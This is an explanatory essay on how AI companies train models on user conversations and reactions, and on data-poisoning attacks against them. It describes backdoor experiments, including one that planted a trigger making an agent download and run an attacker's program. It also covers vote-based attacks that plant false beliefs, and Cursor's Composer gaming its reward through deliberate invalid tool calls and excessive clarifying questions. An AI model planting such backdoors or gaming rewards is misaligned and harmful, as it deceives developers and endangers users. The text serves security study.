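Each server can also work on many users' requests together. A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers that represent the text by large tables of weights. If $W$ is one such table and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ represent the requests of $n$ users, the server can calculate

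$$W\,[x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n] = [Wx_1, Wx_2, \dots, Wx_n]$$

in one operation. Moving $W$ from memory to the processor often takes longer than the arithmetic, so it saves a lot of time to move it once for fifty users instead of fifty times. If every user had a full set of personal weights, the server would lose this saving. Storage would be a problem as well: a model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would take up 100 million gigabytes.

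These costs are a reason not to give each user a separate model, but a weaker reason to avoid online learning in general. A company could apply everyone's updates to one shared model and still process requests together. But it would have to keep sending new weights to thousands of servers, or accept that two people asking the same question might reach different versions of the model.

A shared model that learned live would also create a privacy problem. Suppose someone pastes a colleague's medical letter into a chat. Updating the model on that conversation would make it slightly more likely to repeat the letter's wording in similar contexts, and it might reveal part of the letter to another user who asked about the colleague. A single update would often change the model too little for this to happen, but models can reproduce passages from their training data, and a company could not promise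 that it would never happen. Microsoft's guidance treats the recovery of private training data as an important threat, and as a critical one when it exposes sensitive personal information.

Collecting the data first gives a company time to remove names, passwords and medical details, although it will probably miss some. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, a paper by Facebook researchers, considers another solution, personalizing a copy of the model on the user's own device so that the data never leaves it, but notes that this would require drastically smaller models.

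Finally, a company that releases separate versions can withdraw a bad one. Marshall and colleagues told reviewers to ask whether a team could quarantine hostile data, retrain the affected model and return to an earlier version. The operator of an online learner can save checkpoints too, perhaps every hour, but has to work out which was the last good one, and a lightly poisoned model may seem normal to most users for weeks. Restoring the checkpoint also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

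### Companies still learn from users

Companies still learn from users, but no longer live. A provider stores conversations from accounts whose settings permit it, selects and filters some of them, and turns those into training examples. It then trains a new checkpoint, tests it and loads it onto the servers, where users' conversations with it supply the next round. The cycle can take months, though the company behind the coding tool Cursor has completed it within hours.

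Companies disclose little about how they choose and filter the conversations. In *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, Willison (2023) wanted to reassure people worried about their data but found that he lacked the information to do so. OpenAI's statement that it trained ChatGPT on conversations could mean anything from studying the kinds of questions people asked to training the next model on whole transcripts.

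In 2022, OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It took prompts that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models, and its annotators removed personal information from them. Paid workers wrote good answers to the prompts and ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results.

This gave hostile users much less power than they had in the experiments by Weeks and colleagues, where the chatbots learned to say whatever users had said. InstructGPT's customers supplied only the context, $c$ in the notation of those experiments, and not the response $r$. If someone typed an insult, it would have become the context in an example of how to answer insults.

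Assistants need this kind of arrangement even without trolls. Shuster and colleagues explained that a bot can copy the human side of a conversation if the two sides play similar roles. Users and assistants play different roles, so a model that copied its users would learn to ask for help with a tax form instead of giving it. Developers therefore have to use something other than the users' own lines, such as answers from paid workers, corrections or ratings. Users supply many of the corrections and ratings, which gives attackers another way to influence the model.

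Training on users' chats has become normal practice in the United States. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn whether each company trained on chats, what personal data it collected for this, and what choice it gave users. They read 28 documents, including privacy policies, related subpolicies and help pages, and classified what they found using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law.

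All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The data could include uploaded files and sensitive health details. Only some companies let users opt out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary from the university institute where King works. Some companies let staff read transcripts for training. The four with many other products (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) routinely combined chats with information such as searches and purchases.

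The rules for children varied by company. Google had announced that it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Microsoft said it collected data from users under 18 but did not use it to build language models. Anthropic barred under-18s from having accounts but did not require proof of age.

King and colleagues studied the companies' written policies, not how the companies used the data. A policy may permit a company to use far more data than it actually trains on. The researchers also found that the policies often omitted essential information, which is why they wrote "appear to" in their main finding. They recommended that companies train only on the chats of people who have opted in, and filter out personal information by default.

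In September 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they opted out. OpenAI has the same default for personal accounts but not for business ones. In March 2023, it also stopped training by default on data that developers send through its API (the interface other software uses to access its models). Consumers who keep the default settings therefore contribute much more to these companies' future models than business customers do.

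A hostile user can still try to influence a major assistant's shared weights from an ordinary account, but under batch retraining may have to wait months to see whether an attempt worked. With online learning, the attacker could see the result at once and adjust the next attempt.

### What fixed weights cost

Fixed weights have disadvantages, even for CodeBot's honest users. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March unless someone puts that information in its context. It may also repeat a mistake that a programmer has already corrected a hundred times.

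Some prominent figures in AI consider this a central weakness of current models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, agreed that it was a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought learning through the weights closer than most people assume. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought it was still fairly far off for the most advanced models. Startups are working on it, and the founders of one, Engram, imagine everyone having a model "that's always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and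 Continual Learning*.

There is also a safety argument for learning from the public. A few days after Tay's launch, the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) warned that restricting what a system learns to block bad lessons might also block good ones. Manners differ between cultures and change over time, so programmers cannot write them all down in advance. Shuster and colleagues made a similar case for releasing BlenderBot 3. Paid workers follow instructions about what to discuss, and their conversations are unlikely to match what the public wants. Batch retraining provides much of the same benefit, but with a delay. It is least useful for lessons that matter to only one user or team, such as CodeBot's hundred corrections, because a company has little reason to train one firm's conventions into a model that everyone uses.

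*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes judging systems that keep learning by how far their updates can move them from the tested version, and by whether people can read what they have learned. It expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with unlimited updates to the public. It treats limited updates in plain text as less worrying, because a developer can filter both what the agent saw and what it kept, and can delete the notes if its behaviour drifts too far. But text is easy to copy, so an agent that picked up a harmful goal could pass it on in a file without anyone copying the model's weights.

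## How a small amount of bad training data changes a model

Batch retraining gives a company time to check the data it has collected, but nobody can read billions of documents, and some hostile text will get past any filter. An attacker usually needs to control a noticeable share of the training data to make a model worse at everything, but can plant a hidden response to one odd phrase with very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted such a response with 250 documents, even in a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads).

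### Two problems, one inside the other

Suppose a developer has clean training data $D$, and an attacker manages to add a set of examples $P$. Let $\ell(\theta, z)$ be the error that a model with weights $\theta$ makes on example $z$. The developer knows nothing about the addition and trains as usual:

$$\theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in D \cup P} \ell(\theta, z)$$

The attacker has a different objective, $A$, which is high when the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is to choose the examples that produce such a model:

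$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{B}} \; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of additions the attacker can make, such as "at most 250 documents" or "only text typed into a chat box". This is a two-level problem because testing each candidate $P$ in the second formula requires a full training run, which the first formula describes. The training software still works correctly, but it finds weights that fit data the attacker has changed.

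Attackers can't solve the problem exactly for a large language model, because they would have to retrain it for every candidate $P$. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 study of a much simpler classifier, assumed that the attacker knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. It acknowledged that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, and treated the result as a worst case. Against language models, attackers mostly write many varied examples of the behaviour they want and hope the model learns it.

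Attacks differ mainly in $A$. If $A$ is the model's error on ordinary questions, the attack degrades the model generally. An attack on one topic counts only the answers about that topic, such as the share of questions about Tarnsby Bank that produce Larkfen's number. For a backdoor, one could write the attacker's objective as

$$A(\theta) = \Pr(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{trigger}) - \lambda \Pr(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{no trigger})$$

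where $\lambda$ is how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The second term penalises misbehaviour that an ordinary test would catch.

### A spam filter that counts words

A simple spam filter shows why a backdoor can be so cheap. Suppose the filter has trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The word "meeting" appears in 20 of the spam messages (2%) and 300 of the legitimate ones (30%). The filter gives each word $w$ a spam score,

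$$S(w) = \frac{p_{\text{spam}}(w)}{p_{\text{spam}}(w) + p_{\text{legit}}(w)}$$

where $p_{\text{spam}}$ and $p_{\text{legit}}$ are the shares of spam and legitimate messages that contain the word. "Meeting" scores 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate.

An attacker who wants people to miss their meetings sends 500 spam messages containing the word "meeting", and the filter trains on them as spam. Now 520 of 1,500 spam messages contain the word, about 35%, and its score rises to 0.54. The word has become slightly suspicious, but the attacker had to supply a fifth of the training data. If the filter had started with ten times as much training mail before the attack, the same 500 messages would have raised the rate in spam to only about 7% and the score to 0.18. The attacker would have needed 5,000 messages to raise the score to 0.54.

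Another attacker wants to get spam through the filter, so they invent a word, "quandrel", and send ten harmless messages containing it. The recipients keep the messages, and the filter trains on them as legitimate. No spam message has ever contained "quandrel", so the filter gives it a spam score of 0, the lowest possible. A million more clean messages wouldn't change that, because none would contain the word.

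Real filters are more cautious about rare words. SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, pulls their scores toward a neutral value:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,S(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is the neutral score, and $s$ sets how much weight the filter gives to the neutral score. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, one poisoned message lowers the score of "quandrel" to 0.25, and ten lower it to 0.045. Neither score depends on the total amount of mail. SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 of its most telling words, so one low-scoring word would seldom get an obvious advertisement past the filter, but the attacker can invent twenty such words.

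The percentage of poisoned data therefore matters when poisoned examples have to outweigh clean examples about the same thing. If there are no such clean examples, the attacker needs only enough poisoned ones for the model to learn from, so their number matters rather than their percentage.

The comparison is loose, because a language model keeps no separate tally for each word and new training can disturb anything stored in its weights. But training on clean text that never contains the trigger should do little to change how the model responds to the trigger. The amount of competing text also matters in the fictional helpdesk example. An attacker who wants a model to recommend Larkfen to people asking about Tarnsby Bank has to outweigh all the pages that give the bank's real number. But if someone asks what Larkfen Helpdesk is, the attacker's pages may be the only ones on the subject.

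### Early attacks, on spam filters and instructions

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes itself, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and the filter always trained on the attack emails as spam. The attacker's aim was to make the filter block legitimate mail, by choosing an email $a$ to

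$$\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\,[\,I_a(m)\,]$$

where $m$ is the victim's next legitimate message, $p$ is what the attacker knows about the words it is likely to contain, and $I_a(m)$ is the spam score of that message once the filter has trained on $a$.

The two-level problem is simple enough to solve in this case because putting a word into the attack email raises that word's score without changing any other word's score. The best attack email therefore contains every word that the victim might receive. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim sends every word in a dictionary, while one who knows that a competitor is about to bid for a contract sends spam full of the competitor's name, products and staff.

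The most effective practical version of the dictionary attack used 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make it useless. Measured in words, the attacker supplied most of the training data, so the usual summary, that 1% of the messages ruined the filter, makes the attack sound more efficient than it was. Each attack email contained tens of thousands of words, and when these emails made up 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the clean mail.

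The attack on a single message was harder to detect. An attacker who sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time. A check that measured how much each email damaged the filter caught every dictionary email but could not identify the targeted ones, because the damage appeared only when the target message arrived.

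By 2023 researchers were poisoning instruction data, the fine-tuning examples that pair requests with good responses. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the best-known attack. As Souly and colleagues summarize it, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat an arbitrary word or phrase as negative. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same attack linking James Bond or Joe Biden to positive sentiment, and reports that larger models seemed more susceptible. These attacks each targeted one topic and needed few poisoned examples, but most researchers still described the amount needed as a percentage of the training data.

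### The 250-document experiment

Large models look safe if an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage by increasing the clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same.

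They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

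The researchers tried to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, while a backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests often shows only after fine-tuning.

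To detect gibberish they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gave to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 50 is what one would get by guessing among 50 equally likely tokens every time. The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

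Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made almost no difference to the attack's effect.

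Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. The team saw the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

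The results are strong evidence against measuring backdoors by percentage alone, but they do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant any backdoor in any model. Producing gibberish is easy to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether its pre-training backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

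Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour and a longer training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models, the largest with 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Using only clean data, they then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

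The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try, since a model that issued the command on just 8% of independent tries would reach about the same figure. But a real agent handles many requests, and the attacker may need only one success. On ordinary requests without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command.

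The most effective poison stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, that the command belonged with such paths. These documents reached a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations that showed an assistant misbehaving. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter, and the attacker doesn't need to know what format the finished assistant will use. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones.

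However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run with a rarer and weaker trigger, which had succeeded on 20% of requests with the full 0.1%. The dataset stayed the same size, so the drop could be due to either the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the dataset. Either way, harder behaviours seem to need many more poisoned documents.

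### Damage that clean data dilutes

General degradation behaves more like the word "meeting". In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose compared with an unpoisoned model. The relative increase roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

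A standard argument gives $a = 2$. A little bad data shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean model is at a minimum of the error, where the curve is almost flat, so the error grows with the square of the shift. Cutting the share of bad data from 1% to 0.1% would then cut the damage a hundredfold. But Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with the model's size and the length of training. They suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible. The damage still depends on $\varepsilon$, the share of the data that is bad, so adding clean text reduces the damage.

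Broad changes in a model's character may also require a large share of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. With 6,000 training examples, the broad misbehaviour appeared only after the share of bad examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. An internal feature linked to the misbehaviour became active at 5%, when the model's answers still showed nothing wrong. The size of the dataset never varied, so the threshold might depend on the number of bad examples (1,500 at 25%) rather than their share.

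Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a backdoor worse.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues used the fact that a language model can pass on habits to another model through training data that doesn't visibly contain them, if both models started from the same weights. They told a model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael.

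Next they added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German. Yet the copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

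The likely explanation is that the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both a request for numbers and the name Michael, so either could account for the German habit. Training tends to attach the habit to the numbers, which are the more prominent feature, and it then stays dormant in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show that people ask for numbers without any German habit being involved, which leaves the name. The researchers put this into a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that appears in conversations mentioning the trigger is

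$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ (unrelated to the exponent and the context above) set how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while 100,000 unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned examples, $L$ is again about 0.03, however much matching clean data the developer adds.

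The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. The model needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, as did deleting the names. The effect also extended beyond hidden habits. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks under a special instruction that only the grade mattered. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and clean answers to similar tasks made up the rest, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

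These results come from small models, mostly trained with adapters rather than in full, on data that the researchers built for the purpose. The pattern does not always hold. A 4-billion-weight model learned the German habit without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists, and in earlier work on hidden habits, clean data nearly eliminated the transfer. But the finding means that a company could fine-tune a test model on a suspicious batch of data, see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding the batch to its main dataset. An attacker wouldn't have to supply the clean examples, because a company that trains on users' conversations already has plenty of similar ones. Inspecting the text may not help either, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign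 a model.

### What a user can put into the training data

In these experiments, the researchers gave themselves a large $\mathcal{B}$. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, they wrote the harmful request, the trigger and the compliant answer, and every example they wrote went into training. A hostile contractor might be able to do that, but someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account controls much less.

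A user trying to poison the training data can type anything, including an invented trigger, hundreds of times. The user cannot write the assistant's replies or the company's instructions to the model, choose which conversations the company keeps, or remove the clean examples. If paid workers write the answers, as they did for InstructGPT, the user can plant a trigger but not the response meant to follow it. If the company trains on whole transcripts, the user can try to talk the assistant into giving that response and hope the company keeps the conversation.

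Selecting only some conversations for training also makes an attack harder. If a company trained on one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would have to hold about 250,000 conversations to get 250 of them into the data, and a filter that removed near-duplicates would discard most of those. The attacker would also have no way to know which conversations had been included.

The same attacker has more freedom on the open web, where they can write the whole document. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset. That is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used. The attacker also doesn't need to edit Wikipedia, which volunteers watch closely. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that planting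 text in public comment sections is also feasible, and developed a method for estimating how much of it survives crawling and filtering. *Optimus* lists forums as a similar risk for developers who train chatbots on conversations collected from them.

Poisoned web pages mostly enter at pre-training, so their effect has to survive all the fine-tuning that follows. Conversations with an assistant can enter during fine-tuning, when the datasets are far smaller and less training remains to weaken the effect. A chat user can therefore reach a more sensitive stage of training, but writes only the user's side of each conversation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the user some influence over the assistant's side.

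## Training on users' ratings and reactions

A thumbs-up can make a model more likely to repeat an answer it has already given, although the rating adds no new text to the training data. Companies also learn from reactions that users may not think of as ratings, such as accepting a line of suggested code, deleting it later or sending an annoyed follow-up message.

### From a reaction to new weights

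The developer first turns each reaction into a reward signal, $R$, which might be +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. If the model gave answer $y$ in context $c$, the simplest update to the weights is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid c)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gave to that answer and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The term after $R$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely. A positive reward moves the weights that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Everyone uses the same weights, so one person's reaction slightly changes the answers that other people get to similar questions.

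Most messages get no rating, so a company can train a reward model, which predicts how users would react to an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one for Meta's chatbot from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users leave on its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. The team then had a language model with 70 billion weights write four answers to each prompt, and trained the model on the highest-scoring answer. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

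In a live test, the version that gave Love reactions the most weight received 28% more of them than a version trained without them, but it did worse on the team's measures of helpfulness and safety. Too much weight on the reactions could lead the model to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

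The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react positively to them. Filtering out those examples made little difference. Han and colleagues therefore left them in, along with feedback from adversarial users, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract both.

### Cursor Tab: a vote with every keystroke

The coding tool Cursor has one of the fastest known cycles of learning from users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and it runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a case study by an AI infrastructure company, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer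 would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Programmers don't have to rate suggestions, because pressing the Tab key to accept one counts as positive feedback. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), RLinf's open reproduction of the method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer ignores it for ten seconds.

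The update formula works properly only if the suggestions came from the current weights, because reactions to an older version give a biased estimate of how people would react to the new one. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to collect data for the next, and each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor announced in September 2025 that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected. ZenML points out that Cursor doesn't say how it checks a new version before releasing it to everyone, so it is unclear whether Tab's cycle is very fast batch retraining or closer to online learning.

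### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent, which can edit a whole project and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. Those reactions include whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's post to March 2026. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

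Cursor's "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning) is batch retraining, despite its name, because the company tests the model before releasing it. One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

The gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. In a comparison with live users, its edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

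Composer also found two ways to cheat. One involved tool calls, which are an agent's requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

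The other problem was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a change. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases, Composer had found an unintended way to avoid a penalty, similar to Tab's option of showing nothing for zero reward.

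Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with, because real users with work to finish will complain, which turns each hack into something like a bug report. This reasoning relies on users reacting honestly, and the post does not discuss malicious users. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of its infrastructure partner Fireworks discussed cheating by models, not by users. Cursor may well screen out hostile accounts without saying so publicly.

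Some features of the system would make an attack harder. Cassano declined to describe Composer 2's reward signal, so outsiders don't know exactly what to fake. Most of the model's training happens in simulated coding sessions, and Dzhulgakov called learning from live users "the cherry on top". Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle, so an attacker would have to send at least 250,000 to supply 1% of a cycle. But someone targeting a single obscure software library would only have to send more requests than the few programmers who used it in that cycle, and could see within hours whether the attack had worked.

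Other developers learn from users' reactions, though few give details. The investment firm Greylock's essay *RL in Real Life* names Cognition as another early adopter of live training on accepted code suggestions. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok 4.2 from use and feedback, though this may not involve training directly on ratings.

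*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained on real sessions that ended in a purchase, with a reward based on the item bought. A purchase is harder to fake than a thumbs-up because an attacker has to pay for it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) goes further than Cursor by updating a personal agent while its owner is using it, learning from the owner's corrections and repeated questions.

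### Voting for a false answer

Researchers first studied poisoned feedback from paid workers rather than users. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest worker hired to compare pairs of answers. The worker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The developer trains a reward model on all the workers' comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. If the attack succeeds, adding the trigger to any dangerous request makes the finished model comply.

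The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 200, cut its accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. But the backdoor reliably reached the finished model only when the attacker had mislabelled about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the last stage of training, the language model writes its own answers, and the attacker can neither choose nor label them. Less mislabelled data was enough when the developer trained for longer or the attacker kept to one harmful topic.

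*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only write prompts and vote on responses. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one whenever it comes up. After the company trains on these votes, the model may repeat the false statement to people who never saw the attacker's request.

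The random choice is important because the attacker can only vote for what the model writes. Suppose that the model has just two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. A vote for an answer that the model already gives almost every time teaches it very little, so the effect of each vote is proportional to $1-p$. The attacker gets to cast such a vote only in a share $p$ of attempts. The expected effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

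$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. If the model gave the false answer only 1% of the time, each attempt would have about a twenty-fifth of that effect. The request also worked on a strong model, GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43% of the time, though the researchers did not train it.

They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. One of the false claims was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the question "What is a wag?" Guessing would give 50%, so the votes mostly removed the model's preference for the true statement and created at most a weak preference for the false one. The model's score on a test of general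 knowledge hardly changed, so routine testing would probably have missed the attack.

False financial news was easier to plant. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose false headlines from 34% to 80.7%. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

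However, people seldom ask an assistant to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions instead, 200 votes had no effect on what the model wrote about wags or the financial news. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. But 200 votes were enough to make the model write insecure code, and 60% of its programs then left out a check that protects private data from interception. The model could already write code without this check, so the votes only had to make it more likely to do so.

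*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model prefers and what it writes. The researchers poisoned 10% of the answer pairs in a preference dataset to make a model criticise AI whenever the subject came up. Both models trained on this data learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new questions one produced the criticism 30% of the time and the other 7%.

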